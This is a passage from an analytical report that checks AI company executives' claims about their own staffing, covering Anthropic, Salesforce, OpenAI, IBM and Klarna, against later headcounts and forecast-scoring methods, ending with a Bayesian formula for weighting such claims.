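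But Amodei already had this preference when juniors made up 27% of technical hires, so it can't by itself explain the fall to 9%. To explain the fall, the preference would have had to become much stronger in the same months that agents became useful, and managers would have had to be wrong about the cause. AI probably caused a good part of the fall, but the study doesn't estimate how much. Part of the decline may also have come before January 2026, when teams first began to discuss it, and the managers' account explains that part less well.

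Anthropic's staff records could also leave out some junior work. 腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic kept its administrative staff small partly by using agents and automatic reviews, and partly by outsourcing support requests. The supplier's workers don't appear in Anthropic's headcount, so some of the apparent labour saving may just be work done by another company's employees.

### The critics' objections

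Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares", and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic released the study ten days before its S-1 and one day after pledging 5% of its shares to the public good. Li found that companies talk more about AI around share sales, which is another reason to be wary of the timing.

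The motive Posada describes applies more to some of the findings than to others. Investors and customers would like to hear that agents work six hours for every human hour, and the researchers had a lot of choice over what to count. The fall in junior hiring is less flattering because it gives legislators a reason to act and graduates a reason to apply elsewhere, although it also suggests that Claude can replace paid staff. The researchers go further against the company's interest by conceding that none of its measures to protect workers, which include share ownership and moving people to new jobs, "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

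Outsiders can't reproduce the study because Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data. The S-1 supports the overall growth figures, since a false headcount there could lead to a lawsuit. The junior share has no comparable support, but anyone can check the direction of the change by collecting the company's job advertisements or its employees' public résumés.

Other objections concern the consequences. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to move programming to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Hochstein agrees, because senior engineers start out as junior ones. Neither disputes that the change happened. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that conditions in AI-exposed jobs had worsened before ChatGPT appeared, but he was describing the wider labour market.

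Anthropic's later interviews suggest that the pattern extends beyond its own staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. That matches what UK firms told the Bank of England. The companies interviewed are Anthropic's customers, however, and those that agreed to talk may have had more success with AI than most.

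### What the 2025 statements would have predicted

A forecaster who applied Amodei's figure of half for entry-level job losses to Anthropic's own technical workforce in June 2025 would have come closer to the actual outcome than one who assumed no change. Halving the junior share of technical hires from 27% would have given 13.5%. The actual share was 9%, so the error would have been 4.5 points, compared with 18 for assuming no change. Halving the junior share of technical staff from 21% would have given 10.5%. The actual share was 14%, so the error would have been 3.5 points, compared with 7 for assuming no change.

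Amodei's claim therefore improved the forecast of the technical hiring mix, but a careful forecaster could have made some of that improvement from his 2024 remarks, which showed that he preferred senior recruits. Applying the same "half" to Anthropic's sales, finance and recruiting teams would have been badly wrong. Their work is closer than programming to the entry-level office jobs in his warning, but juniors kept their share of those teams, which grew fastest.

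The statements would not have helped predict Anthropic's total staff. By the end of 2024, the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year. Someone who assumed that it would keep tripling every year would have predicted about 6,400 employees by September 2026, 21% above the true figure. Someone who took the forecasts about code to mean that the company would need no more people would have predicted 940, more than 4,300 too low.

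Amodei did not say that Anthropic would stop hiring. The second forecaster mistook his forecast about the economy for a plan for the firm. The 4,360 extra employees also don't rule out labour savings from AI. At 2025 revenue per employee, the company would have needed about 25,000 people to bring in its latest year's revenue. That is far more than it would have needed without labour savings from AI, because staff don't have to grow in proportion to sales of computing, but the true number could still be well above 5,300.

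### Little effect on the wider labour market

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the workforce study, had already looked for effects of AI across the US. In March 2026 they introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which is based on both the tasks people use Claude for at work and those a language model could do in theory. Anthropic says language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office administration, but actual use covers much less.

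TechInformed reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT appeared. They did find that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had slowed by about 14%, an estimate that was barely statistically significant. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) quotes their hope that a measure set up early would identify disruption more reliably than "post-hoc" analysis.

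McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, repeated the conclusion in July 2026 with newer government data. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities, saying that the Labor Department lists no occupation in which Claude handles every task. In January he had told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable.

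Amodei's warning runs to 2030, so these findings don't refute it, but the unemployment figures showed no sign of it coming true after the first year. The findings are more consistent with what happened inside Anthropic, where the number of employees rose and the junior technical share fell. Anthropic's economists found a small slowdown in the hiring of young workers nationally, and the company itself is an extreme case of it.

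Amodei's views seem to be common among his staff. According to Zhou, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees, who on average expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030. The average among 10,980 American adults was 28%. This makes it less likely that he exaggerates for effect, although people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join such a company, and its employees own shares in it. The two groups agreed that the more of their work AI could do, the higher unemployment would be.

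McCrory wrote in July 2026 that AI would cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year. Others can check this forecast much sooner than the one by Amodei, the company's chief executive. If unemployment jumps by the summer of 2027, especially in occupations where people use Claude to automate work, Amodei's forecast will have been more accurate.

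## Other AI companies' statements and their staffing

Anthropic's leaders said almost nothing about how many people their own company would employ. Executives at several other AI companies have made claims about their staffing, and a few gave a number or a date. Applying the same test to all these claims guards against choosing only those that came true or only those that failed.

### Choosing and scoring the claims

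A claim counts here only if it has a date, concerns the speaker's own workforce, and has a later headcount or hiring record to compare it with. These conditions exclude some of the best-known statements. Suleyman's forecast about lawyers and accountants concerns other people's employees. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, hopes to have 75,000 employees working alongside 7.5 million AI agents in ten years (Angelo, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won't kill entry-level jobs*), but nobody can check that until the mid-2030s. Hood's forecast that Microsoft's headcount will fall again can't be checked until mid-2027.

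Each remaining claim gets verdicts on direction, size and timing. The direction is right if staffing in the named function rose or fell as the executive said. Size is judged only if the executive gave a number, and timing only if they gave a date. Total staff is listed separately because a company can shrink one department while growing overall.

Headcounts come from company reports where available. Few companies publish staff numbers by function, so the figure for a department often comes from the executive who made the claim. Such figures are weaker evidence, since executives are unlikely to volunteer numbers that embarrass them.

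### Salesforce's engineers and sales staff

Salesforce makes software for sales and customer service, and since 2024 it has also sold AI agents called Agentforce. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in December 2024 that the company would hire no more software engineers in 2025 (Martin 2024, *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*). He repeated the plan to investors early in 2025. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI had made engineers 30% more productive and that sales would grow "pretty dramatically" that year.

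In January 2026 Benioff said he had held engineering "mostly flat" at about 15,000 people, and that the company had hired 20% more account executives, the staff who sell to customers. ITPro's *'They're more productive than ever'* concluded that the hiring freeze had happened as he predicted. On an earnings call that May he said engineering was still flat and that Salesforce was growing mostly in sales, according to Burleigh (2026), in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs...*

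Both claims were therefore right about direction and timing, and the engineering claim was also right about size. Taken literally, "no new engineers" was probably false, because some engineers leave every year. If 8% left, Salesforce would have to hire 1,200 to stay at 15,000. A student who stopped applying because of the headline may have missed a vacancy.

Salesforce's total staff, by contrast, rose 9%, from 76,453 at the end of January 2025 to 83,334 a year later, according to its 10-K (Salesforce, 2026). Much of the increase came from its November 2025 purchase of the data company Informatica, which had roughly 5,000 employees. Without the purchase, the total would have grown by only 2% or 3%.

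Salesforce's 10-K doesn't divide staff by function, so the flat engineering figure depends on Benioff's own statement, and he can be imprecise with numbers. In the same January interview, he said that "10, 20, 30,000" companies were using Agentforce, while ITPro found that Salesforce's official figure was just over 12,000. Salesforce also employs "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' teams and build AI agents for them, and a company could keep its engineering department flat while hiring more of these.

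### Salesforce's support staff and graduates

Salesforce's staffing fell most in customer support. Benioff said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, or by 44%. A few weeks earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce wouldn't hire additional support agents, engineers or lawyers, and that its AI agents resolved 85% of customer service inquiries.

Someone who relied on the announced freeze would have expected the number of support staff to stay level or fall gradually as people left. Salesforce could hardly have shed 4,000 people in a few weeks, so most of the reduction had probably happened before Benioff gave a figure. His statement described past changes at the firm, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

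The fall of 4,000 in Salesforce's support staff does not mean that the company dismissed 4,000 people. Ma (2025) reported in *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce* that 51% of the company's first-quarter hiring was internal and that thousands of employees had moved to other jobs. In the customer support section of its 10-K, Salesforce says Agentforce lets support engineers use their time "in a more valuable way", but it does not give the team's size.

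Benioff also said in mid-2025 that AI was doing 30% to 50% of all the work at Salesforce. If people were still doing as much as before, the company would have been getting 43% to 100% more work done. Salesforce (2026) reported that subscription and support revenue rose 13% in the quarter to January 2026, or about 9% without Informatica. Revenue is an imperfect measure of work, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Benioff was counting tasks, such as answered questions and sorted sales leads, many of which had taken people little time.

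In April 2026 Benioff announced that Salesforce was hiring 1,000 graduates and interns to build its AI products. Angelo calls this a reversal of the company's February cuts, which removed fewer than 1,000 roles, some of them in the Agentforce team. The reversal is weaker than it appears, because interns leave after a few months, a thousand people make up only 1.2% of the staff, and Salesforce didn't say in the announcement how many it took on the previous year. A month later Benioff told investors again that he wasn't adding engineers. The two statements are compatible if the graduates replace people who leave.

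Salesforce kept cutting jobs afterwards. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, the company's official notices for the 133 jobs, in Washington state and San Francisco, did not cite AI, although Benioff credits it. According to Kanchwala, in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, Salesforce has not disclosed the size of the round in which a senior manager lost her job after 12 years.

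### Altman's plan to slow OpenAI's hiring

Sam Altman told developers at a public meeting in January 2026 that OpenAI was "planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do much more with fewer people. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he expected many companies to face the same decision. Futurism offers OpenAI's losses of billions of dollars a quarter as a different reason for the slowdown, since a company short of cash would hire fewer people whatever its AI could do.

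Less than two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, with most of the new staff working in product development, engineering, research and sales. The report relied on two unnamed people, and OpenAI did not immediately comment (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*).

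Altman spoke of growing more slowly, so the comparison needs a growth rate from before he spoke. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, put the company's staff at "more than 3,000" in late November 2025. Growing from there to 4,500 by late March means adding at most about 390 people a month, and fewer if the November figure was well above 3,000. Reaching the planned 8,000 by December would take about 370 a month. The reported plan would therefore have kept hiring at about its earlier pace or raised it, not slowed it dramatically.

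The plan may not have gone ahead, however. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), the same profile updated in July 2026, put the staff at roughly 4,500, the same as in March. If that was correct, OpenAI had stopped growing for four months and Altman's January statement was right, but the number may have been out of date. OpenAI was still recruiting, and announced in July that it would more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). Dublin would account for only about 230 of the 3,500 extra people in the plan, though.

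Outside estimates don't settle how many people OpenAI employs. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 10,021 employees in June 2026, more than twice the press figure, and classes it as a financial services company. Li's study of earnings calls also used Revelio data. Such errors may average out over hundreds of companies, but a forecaster following a single firm can't rely on that. If OpenAI goes ahead with its share sale, its registration statement should contain a reliable headcount.

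### Altman's admission about entry-level jobs

According to Commonwealth Bank's *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), Altman said at a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected, and that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he also called the job losses a real risk that he had been right to raise, and added that "it still may" happen.

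This is a forecast about the economy that corrects an earlier one, so it gets no score here. Altman's explanation was that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his emails and messages, then gone back to answering some of them himself. OpenAI's recruitment fits that explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) reports that the new staff would include specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses use the company's tools.

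OpenAI's reported hiring plan was already two months old when Altman spoke in Sydney and withdrew his warnings about jobs. The plan had given forecasters only a mild reason to doubt those warnings, because a company with fast-growing sales hires people whatever happens to office work elsewhere. The published figures also don't show how many of OpenAI's recruits are entry-level workers, the group Altman had worried about.

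### What the laboratories' job advertisements show

For Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Campbell Hutcheson examined the kinds of people AI companies want to hire. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts by type the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI in early March 2026, and compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's with those of a year earlier.

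| Share of open roles | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 18% | 28% | 17% | 31% |
| Of which, helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| Research | – | 7% | – | 12% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. The fastest growth was in technical jobs that help customers put AI to use, which Denain and Hutcheson interpret as a sign that customers struggle to do it alone. Benioff similarly said Salesforce was hiring salespeople because somebody has to explain the technology to buyers in person. During the years when executives at these companies were describing how much work AI could take over, their companies were looking for more people to persuade and train its users.

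The advertisements also show plans that have little to do with automation. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, seven in robotics and 21 for designing its own chips. Anthropic had none for chips, because it doesn't develop its own. xAI advertised 27 jobs preparing and labelling data, work that the other laboratories mostly leave to outside suppliers, so comparing headcounts between laboratories would be misleading.

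Denain and Hutcheson warn that job advertisements don't show a company's current staffing, since twenty openings could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet. They add that some openings may never get filled, and some at OpenAI stay open for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), built from an archive of job boards, lists a safety research post there that had been open for 3.2 years.

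Shares can mislead too. If a laboratory went from 100 openings, 18 of them in sales, to 200 a year later, 56 of them in sales, its other openings would fall from 82% to 72% of the total but rise in number from 82 to 144. The growing share of sales roles is therefore no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted fewer engineers.

The study does provide a little evidence about Altman's claim. The 21 chip jobs were 3% of OpenAI's openings, which implies about 700 in all, and FirstIn counted 749 in August. Recruitment seems to have continued at a similar level through the spring and summer, with neither the surge that a near-doubling of staff might need nor the drop that a dramatic slowdown would suggest.

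### Google and Microsoft

Sundar Pichai said in June 2025 that Google would employ more engineers into 2026, even as AI helped to write more of its code. Alphabet had 187,103 employees at the end of that month and 190,820 at the end of the year, a rise of 2%. The company doesn't publish its number of engineers, so the rise is consistent with his statement but doesn't confirm it. It could have come from hiring in other areas, such as cloud sales.

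Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast released around the start of November 2025 that the company's headcount would grow and that each additional employee would achieve more than one did before AI. He gave no number or date. Headcount had been flat at about 228,000 for a year, and by June 2026 it had fallen by 2%.

Microsoft publishes its headcount only once a year, and it had announced about 9,000 job cuts in July 2025, before Nadella spoke. Part of the fall therefore came before his claim, and staff numbers may have risen for a while afterwards. But in April 2026 Hood forecast a further decline, and Tech Brew reported almost 5,000 more cuts that year. Nadella could still be right in 2028, but anyone who used his remark to predict the following year's staffing would have wrongly expected growth.

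Nadella's case is useful because executives who play down automation attract less scrutiny than those who exaggerate it. He had an obvious reason to reassure staff after a year of layoffs, and his reassurance predicted Microsoft's staffing less well than the finance chief's guidance six months later.

### Amazon and Meta

Jassy's June 2025 claim was about Amazon's corporate staff, who number about 350,000. The company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October and 16,000 more in January 2026, together almost 9% of its corporate staff. The net fall was probably smaller because Amazon kept hiring for some teams, though it doesn't publish a corporate headcount. Its total staff rose slightly, from 1,556,000 at the end of 2024 to 1,576,000 a year later, because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery.

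Jassy was therefore probably right that corporate staff would shrink, and the cuts came sooner than "the next few years" suggested. Yet he denied that AI had driven the October cuts, and Tech Brew reports that Amazon explained the January ones as a way to reduce layers of management. His forecast was a much better guide to Amazon's staffing than to what AI could do. However, Burleigh reports that engineers, whose work AI has changed most, made up nearly 40% of about 4,700 layoffs in New York, California and New Jersey in 2025.

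Meta is harder to score. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably have an AI that year able to work as a mid-level engineer. He did not say how many engineers Meta would employ, though many people took the remark as a threat to engineers' jobs. Meta's staff grew 6% in 2025. A year after that remark, he said that one talented person could now finish projects that once needed big teams, which is closer to a claim about staffing. Meta cut about 8,000 of its 78,865 employees in May 2026, partly to offset its spending on data centres.

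Zuckerberg never predicted a smaller staff. Someone who inferred that from his remark would have been right within four months, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

### IBM's back-office jobs

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made one of the few claims with both a number and a date. In May 2023 he told Bloomberg that IBM had about 26,000 back-office jobs and that he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years, or about 7,800 jobs by 2028.

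Two years later he said that a software agent called AskHR had taken over the work of a few hundred personnel staff, according to Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray*. At a steady pace, IBM would have replaced about 3,100 back-office jobs by then. The published figures put the company well behind that pace, though other departments may have lost jobs he didn't mention, and the pace may quicken as the tools improve.

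Krishna added that IBM's total headcount had risen, because it spent the savings on programmers and salespeople. But IBM's annual reports show a decline from 288,300 employees at the end of 2022 to 282,200 a year later and 270,300 at the end of 2024. He may have had a shorter period in mind, since IBM bought the software company HashiCorp early in 2025. He may well have moved money from an automated department into others, even as the company shrank.

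In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring, including in software development. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of personnel, argued that the companies that hire more beginners now will be the most successful in three to five years, Angelo reports. The tripled intake may still be small if IBM was hiring few beginners before, and the announcement is too recent to check against an annual headcount. Still, IBM's plans show that a claim about automating one function implies little about another. The company planned to automate back-office work but decided it needed more junior programmers, the group that Anthropic has been hiring less.

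### Klarna, a company that buys AI

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, uses AI but doesn't sell it, yet its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was among the boldest executives in his claims about automation. He froze hiring, said in 2024 that an OpenAI chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and told the Financial Times that August that Klarna could eventually manage with 2,000 employees instead of 3,800. This suggests that selling AI isn't the main reason executives exaggerate. Klarna was preparing to list its shares, so it had the same reason as an AI developer to impress investors.

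In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna's automated customer service had been "lower quality", and the company began recruiting people again, according to Emerging Europe. Critics have treated this as proof that his claims had failed.

Klarna had 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, 3,422 at the end of 2024 and 2,907 by autumn 2025. It got about halfway to 2,000 within roughly a year, and it kept shrinking after the supposed reversal. This was possible because outside contractors did much of Klarna's customer service, so neither the 700 agents nor the people it later recruited through a flexible-work scheme would have changed its headcount much. The fall in total staff is therefore poor evidence for the chatbot claim, since it mostly involved other employees.

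### The results together

| Company and date | Claim | Staff in the function | Total staff | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, Dec 2024 | No new software engineers in 2025 | About 15,000, flat | +9% in the year to Jan 2026 | Right | Right | Right |
| Salesforce, early 2025 | Sales to grow "pretty dramatically" in 2025 | 20% more account executives | As above | Right | No number | Right |
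| IBM, May 2023 | AI could replace 7,800 back-office jobs in five years | A few hundred by May 2025 | −6%, end of 2022 to end of 2024 | Right | Behind pace | Open until 2028 |
| Google, June 2025 | More engineers into 2026 | Unpublished | +2% in six months | Unclear | No number | Unclear |
| Amazon, June 2025 | Smaller corporate staff in "the next few years" | 30,000 cuts from about 350,000 | +1% in 2025 | Probably right | No number | Too loose to judge |
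| Microsoft, Nov 2025 | Headcount will grow | Whole company | −2% in the year to June 2026 | Probably wrong | No number | No date |
| Meta, Jan 2026 | One person can do what took big teams | Unpublished | About 8,000 cut from 78,865 | Right, if it was a prediction | No number | No date |
| OpenAI, Jan 2026 | Much slower growth in staff | Whole company | About 4,500 in both March and July 2026 | Unclear | No number | No date |
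| Klarna, Aug 2024 | From 3,800 staff to 2,000 | Whole company | 2,907 by autumn 2025 | Right | Halfway there | No date |

Excluding Klarna, the companies that sell AI made eight claims. Five were right or probably right about direction, one was probably wrong, and two are unclear. Only two of the eight included a number. Salesforce met its number, and IBM was well short of the pace it needed to meet its own. Only Salesforce's two claims were right about timing, and the same chief executive made both.

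Total headcount would have been misleading in several of these cases. It grew at both Salesforce and Amazon while the groups their executives had talked about stayed flat or shrank. Benioff's claim about a hiring freeze was accurate, but it would have looked false if checked against the total headcount in Salesforce's 10-K.

### What past trends would have predicted

A correct prediction is less impressive if the outcome was already likely. Burleigh reports that Salesforce's engineering staff had been level for about two years by May 2026, so the freeze had begun some months before Benioff announced it. Someone who assumed that engineering staffing would stay level would have done as well as someone who believed him. The growth in sales staff was also predictable, since the company had said in 2024 that it would hire 2,000 people to sell its AI products.

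Klarna's case is similar. Its staff fell by about 21% a year between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. At that rate, it would have had about 2,860 employees nine months later, within 50 of the actual number. Siemiatkowski's target of 2,000 correctly implied that staff numbers would fall, but they were already falling.

A forecast that Microsoft's headcount would stay at 228,000 would have been 2% too high, and a forecast based on Nadella's promise of growth would have been less accurate.

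Jassy's memo is the statement most likely to have given outsiders new information. Amazon had cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2022 and 2023 but nothing on that scale in 2024, so its recent record would not have predicted the 30,000 cuts that came within eight months of the memo. But Jassy had already told staff in September 2024 that he wanted fewer managers per employee, and Amazon said it made the larger round of cuts to reduce management layers.

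### Other causes and a biased sample

All of these companies changed their staffing for reasons unrelated to AI during a period that overlaps with the claims. Meta's headcount rose from about 45,000 at the end of 2019 to 86,000 at the end of 2022, as people spent more time online during the pandemic, then fell to 67,000 a year later. That drop of more than a fifth was twice the size of the May 2026 cut and came before coding agents existed.

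Over the same period, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in mid-2023, which made investors less patient with companies that hired ahead of their profits. Burleigh cites an Indeed analysis in which job advertisements for software engineers were 49% below their early-2020 level by early 2025. Because much of the industry had also stopped hiring engineers, Benioff's freeze looks like weaker evidence that AI had reduced the need for them. Openings have since recovered somewhat even as AI tools have become far better, which is hard to explain if AI was the main cause of the slump.

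Acquisitions work in the other direction by adding staff that no executive's claim about automation covered, as Informatica did at Salesforce.

The sample is also small and biased toward famous claims. Journalists remember claims that were startling or later retracted, which is why Klarna appears in nearly every account of the subject. Executives add to the bias by repeating claims that worked out. Benioff brought up his engineering hiring freeze repeatedly in interviews once he could say it had held, while companies whose plans quietly lapsed had no reason to mention them again. An unbiased test would start from a complete list of claims made in one period, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

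Chance is also hard to rule out. Of the six claims by AI sellers that have a verdict on direction, five were right or probably right. Guessing "up" or "down" by coin toss would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. The six claims are not independent either, since two came from Benioff and the rest from large US technology companies that faced the same interest rates and had hired heavily in the same boom.

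## How much weight to give a claim

Outsiders can check too few staffing claims to judge how reliable AI executives are in general. The same executives have made many more forecasts about the technology that include dates, and several people have scored those for accuracy.

### Scores for forecasts about the technology

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that company leaders were slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else too cautious. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

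Todd, who writes about AI, took many of his figures from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
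| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Company leaders pick their own subjects, wording and dates, so their forecasts are harder to score than a panel's. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Multiplying those times by one to three gives a range from June 2025 to September 2026. Google reported 75% in April 2026 and Anthropic more than 80% in May, so even the stretched forecast may have been a little early.

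A similar correction works for longer forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario of very fast AI progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an event they expected in 12 months would take 16.

Other scorers were harsher on executives. *2025 in AI predictions*, one writer's yearly review, covers 12 forecasts about that year, of which one was correct and one partly correct. Two of the 12 came from heads of AI companies. The reviewer marked Amodei's forecast about code false and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and counted one success. Its four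 failures include the same forecasts by Amodei and Musk, plus Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Since two of the failures appear on both lists, the lists together contain three failed forecasts by company leaders.

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring forecasts as simply right or wrong, which ignores how far off they were. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) in 2025. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for such a result was about 2054. If the solution holds, McLau was wrong by nine months and the researchers by about 28 years.

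A collection of famous claims will make forecasters look too optimistic, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect the most from AI, as *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges.

Not all other forecasters were far too cautious. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for the end of 2025, so how cautious forecasters looked depended partly on which ones the surveys asked.

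The outcomes used to check a claim can also be uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within two months, a new Claude model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

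### Accuracy about technology and accuracy about jobs

The forecasters who were least accurate about benchmarks did well on employment. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, and there has been none. In May 2026, by contrast, Altman said OpenAI had predicted the technology well and the effect on jobs poorly, though Reuters noted that he cited no job figures.

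A 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had the same problem. He said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger graded the forecast on employment and reported that the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. By that measure, the forecast would have failed even if the software had improved on schedule.

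Executives who correctly predict revenue growth may even be more likely to add staff. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. An executive who foresaw that growth had good reason to plan for more staff, however many tasks AI took over.

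Executives' fairly good record on technology should therefore add little to anyone's trust in their staffing claims, which need a record of their own.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The standard way to check a forecaster comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They collect pairs of forecasts and outcomes and fit a straight line through them:

outcome = a + b × forecast

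In a regression of outcomes on forecasts, an ideal forecaster has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. If b is 1 but a is 3, outcomes are on average 3 higher than the forecasts, and adding 3 to each forecast corrects them. If b is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme, so high forecasts should come down and low ones should go up.

One series in the study consists of forecasts of business spending on plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962, which resemble today's capital spending guidance. Regressing actual spending on the forecasts gave an intercept of $13.3 billion and a slope of about 0.6. A forecast of $40 billion therefore corresponded to actual spending of about $37.5 billion, and a forecast of $25 billion to about $28.4 billion.

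Mincer and Zarnowitz also divided the average squared error into parts. In this series, 4% came from forecasts that were too low on average, 44% from forecasts that were too extreme, and the remaining 52% from scatter that no straight-line correction could remove. The best straight-line correction would have cut the squared error almost in half, but nobody could have calculated it until the decade was over.

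Because of chance, ten pairs will rarely give an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, even if the forecaster is ideal. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore test both values together to see whether the line is further from the ideal than chance would explain.

An honest, competent forecaster can also fail the test. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecaster whose audience reacts to the forecast. If the forecaster isn't sure how strong the reaction will be, the best forecast is biased, and the intercept and slope differ from 0 and 1. In June 2026, 腾讯科技 reported, Amodei said he had given his earlier warning about job losses so that policymakers could prepare. If they prepared so well that the losses never came, his warning would count as an error in the regression.

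Plans for the firm pose a different problem, because the executive largely controls the outcome. A chief executive who announces a hiring freeze and then enforces it will score well by keeping a promise, which doesn't show any skill at judging what AI can do.

### The weighting formula

Outsiders usually already have some forecast of a firm's staffing, from its size, growth and past hiring. This is the prior. They can then treat an executive's claim as an imperfect measurement of the same thing:

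claim = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the average amount by which claims of this kind miss in one direction. Noise is the scatter that remains after subtracting the bias. If the noise is unrelated to the truth and both follow bell curves, the best new estimate is:

new estimate = prior + w × (claim − bias − prior)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the claim is much noisier than the prior and close to 1 when the claim is much more precise.

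Suppose an outsider expects a department's staff to fall by 5% next year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In one case, the chief executive says in an interview that AI will cut the department's staff by 40%. In the other, the company files a plan for a 10% cut. All the numbers in the table are assumptions.

| | Interview | Filed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | −40% | −10% |
| Bias | −15 points | 0 |
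| Noise (standard deviation) | 20 points | 5 points |
| Claim after removing bias | −25% | −10% |
| w | 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2 | 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8 |
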